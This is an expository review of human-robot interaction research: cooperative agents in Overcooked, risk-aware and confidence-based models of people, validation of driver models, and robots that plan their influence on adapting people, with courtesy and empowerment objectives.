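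By late 2026, an agent could cooperate with strangers in an unfamiliar game kitchen without learning from recordings of people. Such recordings may still help, since Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their agent with one trained on a human model. Training with varied partners can also fail if none of them shares the person's goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which a person wants to make tomato soup, but the agent has practised with many partners who were all trying to make onion soup. The agent adds onions to the person's tomatoes and produces a soup worth nothing.

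Overcooked may also be too easy a test. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that training an agent on more varied states nearly closes the gap between its performance with a copy of itself and with a stranger, and concludes that the original game is inadequate for comparing methods. In the original game, both players can also see the whole kitchen, unlike a person and a robot in a real house. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, restricted each player's view and trained an agent to estimate where its unseen partner was and what that partner would do next. With 12 unfamiliar simulated partners, the agent scored 249 in an open layout, where the best alternative scored 165.5. In the hardest layout, it scored 25.4 against the best alternative's 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

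Agents still coordinate less well with people than with other agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with several agents, and these human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents. The paper attributes this to differences in the players' experience.

### Stopping at a yellow light

The agents in these kitchens learned their partner's behaviour from data or practice. Most of the planners for cars and robot arms instead assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are always most likely to choose the option with the highest expected reward. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on choices that involve risk in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*.

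In one study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light on their way to return a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating had the higher expected reward, but most people said they would stop. The noisily rational model can't reproduce this result, because with two options it gives the one with the higher expected reward a probability of at least 50%, whatever the value of its rationality parameter β.

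The alternative comes from *cumulative prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics. It changes both the rewards and the probabilities before applying the exponential formula:

v(R) = R^α for a gain R, and −λ(−R)^κ for a loss

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With α below 1, a gain five times as large feels less than five times as good. With λ above 1, losses weigh more than gains. With γ below 1, small chances loom larger than they should. (The full model has a separate version of γ for losses.)

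In another task, a person and a robot arm stack cups into either a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 that collapses 80% of the time. The unstable tower is worth 0.2 × 105, or 21 points on average, so the noisily rational model predicts a slight preference for it. If α is 0.88, the sure 20 points feel like 14.0 and the gamble feels like 0.2 × 60.1, or 12.0, so the person prefers the stable tower. If γ is also 0.61, the 20% chance feels like 26%, which raises the gamble to 15.7, and the person prefers the unstable tower. The theory can fit either preference, so an engineer needs data from people to set its parameters.

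Fifty people answered a survey about the towers, and most preferred the stable one. The risk-aware model fitted their answers much better than the other model did, but Kwon and colleagues had fitted both models to those same answers, and the risk-aware model has more parameters. They acknowledge that it could overfit when data are scarce.

The laboratory study is more convincing. Ten people built towers with a real robot arm and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware model, the teams finished faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both).

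The options in these choices were close in value, 21 points against 20. When the researchers made one option at the traffic light much better than the other, people picked it 93% of the time. An engineer could also keep the noisily rational formula and add a reward for certainty to r_H, since r_H only has to reproduce behaviour. The experiments are evidence against using points or fines directly as a person's reward.

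### A driver model that leaves the road

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) tested the driver model behind Sadigh's best-response planner. That model had helped a car influence ten people in a simulator, but nobody had checked it against real traffic.

One study used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the driver's reward weights in each of 5,581 lane changes to the left, taken from drone recordings of German motorways. The calculation failed for 2,302 of them. In nearly all of these failures, it had moved toward rewarding the driver for straying from the preferred speed.

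They then put each of the other 3,279 modelled drivers back in the scene it had learned from and gave it the exact future paths of the surrounding vehicles. All of the human drivers had changed lanes safely.

| What the modelled driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

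If we include the failed calculations, the method reproduced fewer than a quarter of the original lane changes. Even those left less room than the human drivers had. At the moment of changing lanes, the human drivers would have hit the vehicle ahead in about five seconds if the closing speed had stayed the same, compared with about two seconds for the model.

Many of the crashes happened because the reward function penalises being close to another vehicle, whichever way that vehicle is moving. A driver who pulls into a busy left lane moves closer to the cars there, and the available features can explain this only if the driver hardly minds being close to cars. The modelled driver then has no incentive to change lanes, so it stays where it is and runs into the vehicle ahead. More data wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the features, not their weights. Siebinga and colleagues suggest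 penalising a short time to collision instead of a short distance.

The test was harsh in that the modelled drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, too short a horizon to include the benefit of overtaking a lorry. A longer horizon might have prevented some of the failures. The results still show why an engineer shouldn't rely on average position error, the measure Schwarting and colleagues used for their merges. A predicted path can be only a metre from the real one and still clip a car in the next lane.

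Regulators need sound driver models too, because they may judge automated vehicles against them. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* examined two models of a "competent and careful" driver. One didn't meet that description, and the other seemed too careful.

### Losing confidence in the model

Since no model will cover everything people do, a robot can watch for signs that its model is failing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues do this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) by reinterpreting β. They take a low β to mean that the robot can't explain what the person is doing, not that the person is erratic. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but a drone that can't see the spill should still stop trusting its forecast of their path.

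The drone repeats these steps as it flies:

1. It calculates how likely the person's latest movement was under each of about ten values of β.
2. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, b′(β) ∝ b(β) × P(u_H | x_H, β, θ_H), where x_H is the person's position.
3. It forecasts the probability that the person will be at each place at each future moment, averaging over its belief about β.
4. It rejects any path that has more than a 1% chance of a collision at some moment, and takes the best of the rest.

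For example, suppose a walker can go straight towards a goal or veer left or right, with a penalty of 1 for veering. The drone considers two values of β, 10 and 0.05, which Fisac and colleagues used as examples of high and low confidence.

| What the drone has seen | Probability that β is 10 | Probability that the next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 16% |
| One step straight ahead | 0.74 | 8% |
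| Four steps straight ahead | 0.99 | 0.5% |
| Four straight, then one to the right | 0.01 | 32% |

After four predictable steps, the drone may pass on the walker's left. One unexpected step to the right makes it keep clear of both sides, and the risk would fall back under 1% only after eight more straight steps. In the full method, older observations gradually lose their influence, so the drone would recover sooner, but its predictions would never become quite as confident.

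Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When people avoided a spill missing from the drone's model, the drone that adjusted its confidence usually kept further away from them than drones with β fixed at 10 or 0.05, and reached its goal sooner. When people headed somewhere unexpected, it reached its goal several seconds sooner while keeping a similar distance. When the model was right, adjusting the confidence made little difference. The recorded walkers couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't react.

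The planner checks each moment separately and takes the highest figure as the risk for the whole path, so a path that meets the 1% limit can have a total risk above 1%. If the risk were 1% at each of 20 moments, and those risks were independent, the total would be 18%. The true figure would be lower because a person's positions from one moment to the next are closely related, and the drone can also change course as it goes. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic.

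### People who take no notice

A drop in confidence makes the forecast vaguer in every direction. Sometimes the robot can work out what is wrong with its model, for example that the person hasn't seen the robot or expects it to do all the avoiding. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, build this possibility into the person's objective:

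person's cost = distance from goal + effort + c × penalty for being near the robot

The switch c is 1 for a concerned person and 0 for an unconcerned one. The robot works out the best action for each kind of person, looking several steps ahead. It assumes people take that action half the time and otherwise pick at random from 25 ways of moving. It updates its belief about c after each step.

With these settings, the robot learns fast. An action that only a concerned person would take has a probability of 0.52 under c = 1 and 0.02 under c = 0, so seeing it once takes the robot from 50% to 96% sure that the person is concerned. But the robot usually learns nothing while it and the person are still far apart.

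The robot keeps half a metre away from anywhere that the person has at least a 5% chance of occupying. In a test, a small wheeled robot recognised both kinds of person. Its path score, which adds up its squared distance from its goal over time, was 62% worse with the unconcerned person because the robot had to do all the avoiding. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh give one figure for each kind of person, so the 62% may not be typical. The calculation is also slow, and in this test the robot looked only two steps ahead.

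A person who glances up now and then fits neither setting of the switch. The random half of the model partly protects against this, but it gives running backwards the same probability as slowing down.

### Planning for anything the person could do

The most cautious approach needs no model of what people want. An engineer sets limits on what a person can physically do, such as a top speed and acceleration, and the robot plans for the worst action within those limits. Let d(x) be the distance between the robot and the person, less the separation they need. The planner starts with V(x) = d(x) and repeats this update for every state until the values stop changing:

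V(x) = min{ d(x), max over u_R of [ min over u_H of V(x′) ] }

The robot picks the action that keeps it furthest from the person, and the imagined person then picks the action that brings them closest together. V(x) is the margin the robot can guarantee from state x. If it is positive, the robot can avoid a collision whatever the person does. Control engineers call this *reachability analysis* because it finds the states from which a collision can be reached. Fisac and colleagues also use this kind of calculation to bound how far a disturbance such as wind can push the drone off its planned path.

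The safety guarantee holds only if the person stays within the limits the robot assumes. Suppose the merging car enters a gap at a steady 28 metres per second, and the driver behind is doing 30. The driver may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared before noticing the car, and then brakes at 4. If the driver notices within one second, the distance between the cars shrinks by at most 5 metres. If the driver is looking at a phone and takes three seconds, it shrinks by as much as 23 metres. If an engineer assumed one second, the proof would be valid under that assumption, but the car could still cause a crash when a driver took longer to notice it.

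Wide limits on what a person might do can leave a robot with no permitted action. Fisac and colleagues' drone flew at up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, in a space 3.66 metres square, near people walking at about 1 metre per second. Someone in the middle could reach any corner in about 2.6 seconds. If the drone had to be safe from a person determined to walk into it, it couldn't safely share the space.

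| Approach | What it assumes about the person | What it guarantees | What the caution costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence | Doesn't react to the robot; surprises show up in past movements | At most a 1% collision risk at any moment, if the forecast is right | Wider detours after a surprise |
| Allowing for unconcerned people | Is concerned or unconcerned, with some random actions | Half a metre from anywhere with a 5% chance of holding the person, if the forecast is right | A longer way round people who take no notice |
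| Worst case | Stays within physical limits | No collision, if the limits are right | Keeping away even from people who would make room |

Adjusting its confidence would do little to help the merging car, because a distracted driver does nothing surprising until it is too late. Allowing for unconcerned drivers has the same weakness unless the car nudges first to see how the driver reacts. A worst-case planner doesn't need evidence about the driver. In a tight gap it assumes the driver won't brake, so it waits and earns 4. If half of drivers are distracted, it earns 6.6 more than it would by treating them all as attentive. But in a steady stream of traffic with no long gaps, the same rule would keep it waiting indefinitely at the side of the road.

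## What happens as people get used to the robot?

A car that always waits for a long gap may meet the same commuters every morning. Within a few weeks they learn that it will wait, and some who would once have made room stop doing so. Because the car's caution has changed how they drive, a forecast of their driving that an engineer fitted in the first week is now out of date.

With repeated contact, the robot's past behaviour shapes the person's policy, just as being cut off changes how a driver reacts. An action can therefore earn a good reward now and still be a mistake, because of how people will treat the robot next time.

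### When should a robot insist?

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues limit the history to the last k steps. Their *bounded-memory adaptation model* assumes that a task can be done in a few ways, and that the person and the robot each follow one of them. The person works out which way the robot has mostly followed over those k steps, then switches to it with probability α and otherwise carries on. The number α is the person's *adaptability*, which ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches at the first opportunity.

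Suppose a person and a robot have ten steps to turn a table (the rewards are invented). Each step earns 2 points if both turn it the robot's way, 1 point if both turn it the person's way, and nothing if they pull against each other. The person starts by turning it their own way and, after each clash, switches to the robot's way with probability α.

A robot that gives way at once earns 10 points. If it insists throughout, the first step earns nothing, and by step t the person has switched with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹, so

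expected total from insisting = 2 × Σₜ [1 − (1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹]

This comes to 16.0 points when α is 0.5 and 3.9 when α is 0.05. The robot should insist with the first person and give way to the second.

It doesn't have to settle this for all ten steps at once. If n steps are left and the two still disagree, giving way earns n points. Insisting once more earns nothing on this step, then an average of 1 + α on each of the remaining n − 1 steps, if the robot gives way should the person refuse again. Insisting is better when

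α > 1 / (n − 1)

With an α of 0.5, the robot should keep insisting until only three steps are left, when the two choices are equally good. With an α of 0.05, insisting is worthwhile only if more than 21 steps remain.

A robot meeting someone new doesn't know α, so the planner treats it as a hidden part of the state. Suppose its two possible values are equally likely at first. Each refusal makes the lower value more probable, while the robot needs a higher chance of success as fewer steps remain.

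| Refusals so far | Steps left | Probability that α is 0.5 | Chance that the person switches next | Chance needed to make insisting worthwhile | Robot should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.111 | Insist |
| 1 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.205 | 0.125 | Insist |
| 2 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.148 | 0.143 | Insist |
| 3 | 7 | 0.13 | 0.107 | 0.167 | Give way |

A robot that insists three times and then gives way earns 12.0 points on average, compared with about 10 if it always insists or always gives way. Compared with always giving way, it earns 1.7 fewer points with the stubborn person and 5.6 more with the adaptable one.

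### Two tables

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn a table together with a robot and watched the result on video. The robot's preferred direction left it facing the door, so its sensors could detect the exit. Participants didn't know this, and the researchers kept only those who had initially chosen the other direction.

One group worked with a robot that never gave way, so everyone in it ended up doing things the robot's way. One person in this group called the robot "stubborn". Another group swapped roles with the robot so that it could learn their preferences, a method called cross-training, and 6 of 23 people (26%) ended up doing things the robot's way. With the robot that estimated α, 13 of 23 did (57%), significantly more than with cross-training (p = 0.036). People also found the robot that estimated α more trustworthy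 than the one that never gave way (p = 0.048), and about as trustworthy as the cross-trained one.

In this study k was 3. In an earlier pilot k was 1, and in 23% of cases the person and the robot kept switching plans at the same time, so they still disagreed. The robot wrongly inferred that the person was willing to adapt when they were returning to their original plan.

Nikolaidis and colleagues then used a physical robot arm, which 51 people steered with a joystick to clear two bottles off a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers set the robot to prefer the other one. Everyone did the task three times.

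| How the arm behaved | People | Went for the robot's bottle | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always went to its own bottle | 18 | Every time | Lower than when it estimated α (p = 0.010) |
| Estimated α | 16 | 9 people on the last try, 12 at least once | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Always followed the person | 17 | 2 people at least once | Not significantly different from 3.94 |

The team performance score was 11 for the robot's bottle and 10 for the person's, and the arm that estimated α scored between the other two. But neither bottle was really better, so the score measures only how often people went along with the robot. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can change people's minds without losing much of their trust, but it did not test whether they would be as forgiving if the robot's choice turned out worse.

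The balance was also sensitive to the penalty for disagreement in the robot's reward, which was set at 0.32 per step. In simulations, any smaller penalty made the robot ignore the person completely, and a penalty of 0.45 or more made it follow them almost every time.

Sometimes a robot can ask people to change what they're doing. In a later online version of the table-turning task, everyone switched when the robot could give instructions such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", compared with 60% when it only moved. People trusted the robot about the same amount in both cases. When the robot instead told people that it knew the best way to do the task, it didn't help, because they didn't believe it.

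### What people learn from a robot that gives way

The model treats α as a fixed trait. Nikolaidis and colleagues checked this by having 43 people repeat the table-turning task. Only 13% of those who had insisted on their own way in the first part tried the robot's way in the second. The researchers had expected many of them to try it, because they trusted the robot more after the first part. However, these people had got what they wanted by insisting, and were now more confident that insisting would work again.

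What people learned about the robot carried over to a different task. In another study, 58 people turned the table with the robot and then met it in a simulated hallway, where either the person or the robot had to change sides. Of those who had insisted on their own way of turning the table, 79% also refused to change sides in the hallway. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

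These people may not just have been stubborn, since half of those who had gone along with the robot over the table refused to in the hallway. If roughly equal numbers had held out and gone along the first time, only about 35% of the whole group changed sides in the hallway, compared with 48% of the 65 people in a separate study who did only the hallway task. The comparison across studies is rough, but it suggests that working with an accommodating robot made people less accommodating.

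The ten-step example stops at the tenth step, so it leaves out the effect on later meetings. Suppose giving way lowers a person's α from 0.5 to 0.05. The robot's highest expected score at each later meeting then falls from 16 points to 10. If the robot meets this person every day, the total loss soon exceeds anything it could gain today by giving way.

### Learning how a partner changes

To take such losses into account, a robot has to predict how a person's behaviour will shift from one meeting to the next. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, had a robot learn this from experience instead of giving it a formula. They assume that the partner has a strategy, z, which stays the same during one encounter and may change before the next. The change depends on the current strategy and on τ, the record of what happened in the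 encounter:

zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f(· | zⁱ, τⁱ)

The robot never sees z. It learns in three connected steps:

1. A neural network reads the record of the last encounter and turns it into eight numbers, which stand for the strategy the partner will use next.
2. Another network uses those numbers to predict what the robot will experience in the next encounter. Training adjusts both networks until the predictions are accurate.
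3. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that takes the eight numbers as an input and earns the most reward over many encounters.

The robot's total utility covers many encounters, so it has a reason to accept slightly less in one of them if that moves the human towards a strategy that suits the robot better.

Xie and colleagues tried this with two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the goalkeeper had last blocked a shot. A goalkeeper that moved at random stopped 18% of shots, and one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning stopped 44%, mostly by guarding one side. The goalkeeper that learned the striker's pattern stopped 91%. It also got a bonus for blocks on the left, and it got the striker to aim 41% of shots there, compared with about a third for a version that planned one encounter at a time. The maximum possible was about half, because the striker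 never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

The robot played against only one person, an expert who also aimed away from where it had last blocked. The learning goalkeeper stopped 29 of the expert's 40 shots, and the ordinary one stopped 18. However, this learning goalkeeper was the version that planned for a single encounter. Xie and colleagues found that the version that influenced its opponent was too brittle to use with people, because it blocked with the edge of its paddle and missed when a human shot was slightly off. They had planned a study with more than ten players, but the pandemic restricted access to the laboratory.

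*RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) addressed a more basic difficulty, that people adapt in different ways. Its robot used four past encounters to infer what kind of partner it had. When it met a new kind, it relearned only its model of the partner and chose from movements it already knew. In the test, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks across a table, some further than others, and a person stacked them into a tower. The robot was rewarded for a particular order, which it never told the person. Eighteen people each built 35 towers, and by the last five, this robot was earning significantly more reward than one using an earlier method (p < 0.001).

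The researchers had told participants how to build, for example from the top down or from the middle outwards, because they feared that everyone would otherwise use the same method. The robot therefore had to learn a rule that mostly stayed the same, which is easier than keeping up with a driver who is working out how to beat the robot. With two robots and three building rules, each combination also had only about three people.

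### Keeping drivers guessing

In a study by Sagheb and colleagues, drivers met a best-response car 36 times and learned to beat it. They had already practised until they could reliably get expert scores on an empty road, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain why the car lost its influence. In an online version with 45 people, participants passed the car more often by the end on the highway and at the junction, but at the roundabout they had rarely yielded from the start.

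Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is to plan for the person's changing beliefs about the robot. In the simplest version, the robot gets a bonus for keeping the person uncertain about what it wants:

R_R + λ H(b_H)

Here b_H is the person's belief about the robot's reward, and H is the same entropy measure that Sadigh used to reward a car for probing a driver to reduce its own uncertainty about them. This robot instead gains by making the person more uncertain about it, which is close to the opposite of legible motion.

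One experiment compared two policies for a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of people carrying blocks across a room. Under the usual best-response policy, the drone always backed off when someone came within a set distance. Under the new, unpredictable policy, it switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance. Eleven people crossed paths with the drone 25 times under each policy, and it spent much less time backing up under the unpredictable one (p < 0.001). Some of the difference may be because the unpredictable policy sometimes let people come closer before the drone reversed.

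A driving study with 20 people is more informative because it included a best-response car with random noise added to its controls. Each person met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at a junction. The noisy car lost its influence much as the one without noise did, while a car that planned for the driver's adaptation continued to slow people down or cross ahead of them. Random noise evidently isn't enough to preserve a car's influence. Drivers may need to be unsure whether the car will yield, not just where it will be in half a second.

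The narrowing road shows why that could work. A rational driver there waits once the robot's chance of holding its course is above a third, so a robot that yields half the time would still deter that driver.

People don't enjoy it, though. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive in a simulator while a robot car tried to merge in front of them, 20 times with each of three versions of the robot. The ratings are medians on a seven-point scale.

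| Robot car | How far people got along their lane | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields predictably | Furthest, and further as the merges went on | 5 | 5 |
| Keeps people uncertain | Less far | 2 | 2 |
| Switches between the two | Less far | 3 | 4 |

The third car became unpredictable when fewer than 60% of its recent merges had succeeded, or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield. It held people back about as well as the second car and lost less of their trust. But people were still less comfortable with it than with the car that yielded, and they found it harder to predict.

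The progress people made against the yielding car is the best laboratory evidence here that drivers exploit a cautious vehicle. It is less clear that making the car unpredictable is the solution. In simulation, Mun and colleagues also tried a car that was assertive and predictable, and the simulated driver got about as far against it as against the yielding one (1,963 against 1,958, compared with 1,534 for the unpredictable car). They conclude that predictability matters more than whether people expect the car to be assertive. However, they had programmed the simulated driver to be cautious when uncertain and aggressive when sure of what the car would do, so the result follows largely from that rule. The logic of commitment implies the opposite, since a driver who is sure that a car will hold its course has good reason to wait. The study with real people didn't include an assertive, predictable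 car.

### Stepping out in front of a car that always stops

In 2018, Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, applied similar reasoning to pedestrians. He used game theory to argue that they could cross in front of driverless cars with impunity, because the cars would avoid any risk of hitting them. This could make city streets better for walking, but it would also slow the cars down and might discourage people from using them.

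Some invented numbers show how the incentive changes. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing now instead of waiting, and loses 1,000 if the vehicle doesn't stop. If p is the probability that it doesn't, crossing is worth

(1 − p) − 1,000p = 1 − 1,001p

One human driver in 500 might be looking at a phone, which makes crossing worth about −1, so the pedestrian waits. If a driverless car fails to stop only once in 100,000 times, crossing is worth 0.99. A pedestrian who knows the car is this reliable will cross, even if the car isn't timid.

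The delay this would cause depends on how busy the street is. Suppose the car can move off once nobody has stepped out for six seconds. If people step out at random, once every ten seconds on average, the car waits about two seconds. If they step out once every two seconds on average, it waits about 32 seconds.

In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the driverless taxi company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy. According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), the cars now hesitate less, pass closer to obstacles and overtake more quickly.

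People have noticed, including a pedestrian who told The Wall Street Journal he was surprised when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. electrive lists illegal U-turns and cars rolling through stop signs, and the introduction to NPR's interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) adds abrupt lane changes.

Waymo confirmed the change in programming, but the incidents are anecdotes. We can't tell from them whether the cars now break more rules than human drivers do, or whether pedestrians and drivers treat the cars differently as a result. Ludwick gave disruption as the reason for the change, and a hesitant car can hold up a street even if nobody takes advantage of it, so Waymo's decision doesn't show that people had been exploiting its cars.

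To measure exploitation, researchers could count how often pedestrians step out in front of driverless cars and ordinary ones on the same streets, then count again after a software update makes the driverless cars more assertive. If Millard-Ball is right, people should step out more often in front of the driverless cars at first, and the difference should shrink as they learn of the change. The pedestrian in San Francisco concluded after one encounter that the programming had changed, but a visitor who had heard only that driverless cars always stop might still step out.

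## How far should a robot plan its effects on people?

A more assertive car gets through a busy street partly by making other people wait, and nobody has to program that effect. A planner that predicts how a driver will respond to each plan can raise the robot's utility by changing that response. In the best-response derivation, the term (∂R_R/∂**u_H**)(∂g/∂**u_R**) represents this effect, and whenever it is nonzero, the robot can gain by changing what the person does. Fisac and colleagues' simulated car drove up close behind a slower driver to clear the lane, although its reward had no term for tailgating.

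Sagheb and colleagues define influence as a change in a person's behaviour that increases the robot's own reward. A robot that startles a driver without increasing its own reward isn't influencing them in this sense. The definition covers the effects that a reward-maximising planner would tend to repeat, but it doesn't account for how they harm or inconvenience the person.

In the two-speed example, the driver wanted to travel at 30 metres per second and the robot earned reward for slowing them down. By planning for the driver's response, the robot moved from 28 to 24.4, which gained it 16.2 and cost the driver 13.7. Suppose the designer now adds the driver's utility to the robot's objective with weight w. After the driver responds, that utility is −(30 − u_R)²/2, so the robot's best speed is

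u_R = (61 + 30w) / (2.5 + w)

| Robot's objective | Robot's speed | Robot's utility | Driver's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the driver's response | 28 | −81 | −2 | −83 |
| w = 0 | 24.4 | −64.8 | −15.7 | −80.5 |
| w = 1 | 26 | −68 | −8 | −76 |
| w = 10 | 28.9 | −89.9 | −0.6 | −90.5 |

With equal weights, the robot still slows the driver down, but by less. Compared with driving at 28, the robot gains 13 and the driver loses 6.

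### Charging for inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that as planners got better at predicting responses, cars went from too cautious to too aggressive. Their remedy charges the car only for the cost it adds to the other driver. In terms of costs (utilities with the sign reversed), the objective is

C_R = C_self + λ max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_self is the car's own cost, C_H is the driver's cost when responding to the car's plan, and C_alt is what the driver's cost would have been in some alternative. The second part is the *courtesy term*, and λ sets its weight. Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives:

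- The robot car isn't there.
- The robot car does whatever is best for the driver.
- The robot car carries on as it was.

The choice of baseline matters when, for example, a driver wants to turn right in front of a robot car coming from the left. If the robot weren't there, or acted only to help the driver, the driver would turn at once, so a robot with either of those baselines slows down in simulation. If the robot kept going, the driver would have to wait, so a robot with that baseline goes first and counts no inconvenience to the driver.

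Sun and colleagues subtract a baseline, C_alt, from the driver's cost so that the car isn't penalised for trouble it didn't cause. C_alt doesn't depend on the plan the car is considering, so subtracting it doesn't by itself change which plan is best. But the penalty stops at zero, so the baseline affects the decision only if the car could leave the driver at least as well off as in the alternative. In the two-speed example, all three baselines give a speed of 26 when λ is 1. When λ is 10, a car whose baseline is an empty road drives at 28.9, giving up 8.9 points to save the driver 1.4, while a car whose baseline is carrying on at 28 stays at 28.

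Under the third baseline, the penalty disappears once the car has slowed to 24.4, even though the driver is still stuck behind it. The car replans constantly, and each time it does, staying at 24.4 counts as carrying on.

The driver's reward is also a flawed measure of harm. The rewards in the merging example only reproduce how each driver behaves, so a courtesy term that used them would penalize the car less for endangering the distracted driver than for endangering the attentive one.

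In other simulations, on a road at one-tenth scale, the car left a larger gap when merging as λ rose, and merged behind the human if the human was going fast enough. With a high λ, a car facing a blocked lane backed up to stop a third vehicle from getting in the human's way. Sun and colleagues concede that this maneuver may not be practical. Because the car was courteous to only one person, it also ignored the third vehicle's delay. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) instead has cars weigh their own delay against the extra delay they cause to traffic as a whole.

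A courteous car also has to know what the other driver cares about. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that drivers can realistically consider each other's safety and comfort, but not goals they can't see, such as an exit someone needs to reach.

### Are human drivers courteous?

Sun and colleagues tested this on 153 recorded left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They used 100 of them to learn two cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning, one with the courtesy term and one without, and then planned paths for the other 53. The paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to the human drivers' own and left more room for the driver behind.

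An extra term will always improve the fit to the training data, so the result on the 53 unseen lane changes matters more. It suggests that people respond to something like courtesy. However, a driver who leaves more room also lowers their own risk of being hit from behind. The selfish version penalised closeness to other cars but ignored how fast they were approaching, so the courtesy term may partly have made up for a poor measure of safety.

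Even if people drive courteously, a designer can't infer from their driving what λ should be. Sun and colleagues note that we may not want a car to optimise a model of human drivers, and suggest that designers might set λ above the human level, particularly for cars with no passengers.

### Persuading and asking

The planner in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* has no courtesy term. It plans in two stages, assuming that the other driver keeps their current role as leader or follower during the first stage and then reconsiders it. It got most simulated leaders to give way by taking this later decision into account when planning the first stage.

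When the other driver started as a follower, the robot arrived first in 96.4% of runs with the persuasive planner and 97.9% without it, so the planner helped only with drivers who would otherwise have gone first. Since both cars wanted to get through quickly, much of the robot's gain was probably a loss for the other driver, though the simulations recorded only who arrived first. A courtesy term that compared the other driver's outcome with what it would have been in the robot's absence would have penalized the robot for many of those successes.

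Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, take nearly the opposite approach. Their robot must complete a task again and again while working alongside someone whose task it doesn't know. It computes one set of rules for itself and another for the person, rather than a single strategy. The person's rules list actions they must never take, actions they must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions from which they must keep choosing at least one. If both follow their rules, the robot's task succeeds.

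The robot first tries to adapt to the person. It picks at random among the actions its rules allow, so if one way of doing the task keeps failing, it will eventually try another. It asks the person to change only when they break their rules more often than a set threshold or could make a move that would ruin the task for good.

In a demonstration, a robot arm and a person took turns placing blocks on a grid of nine squares. The robot's goal was to fill at least four squares with no two blocks side by side, while the person's was to fill a diagonal. A full diagonal plus one more corner satisfies both goals, so the robot could work towards that arrangement without asking the person for anything. If the person kept blocking every solution, a display showed a request to move a particular block.

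Gitelson and colleagues also ran the method in the Overcooked kitchen with a simulated person. The robot and the person each had a recipe that the other didn't know.

| Recipes | What happened |
|---|---|
| Both want three onions | Every soup suited both, and the robot never asked for anything |
| Robot wants at least two onions, person at most two | Over 70% of soups suited both when the robot rarely asked, and up to 95% when it asked more often |
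| Robot wants three onions, person wants two | No soup suited both; with a threshold of 7%, each got their own recipe about half the time |

The threshold has much the same role as λ, because in the last case it decides whose soup gets made. But here the robot exerts its influence through a request, which the person can see and refuse. If they keep refusing for ever, the robot is no longer guaranteed to complete its task. The simulated cook followed a fixed random strategy, so the results don't show how real people would react to the requests. A car merging at 30 metres per second also has no time to put a request on a screen.

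### Protecting what a person can do

A courteous robot needs a good estimate of what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to do without one. Their robot considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and predicts how well someone pursuing each goal would do. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C_g²

where C_g is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, reduced for delay. Someone who can certainly reach any of four motorway exits has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a robot car blocks the lane so that two of those exits become a matter of chance, at 50% each, the sum falls from 4 to 2.5 and the driver's power to 1.3 bits. The robot counts this as a loss whichever exit the driver wanted.

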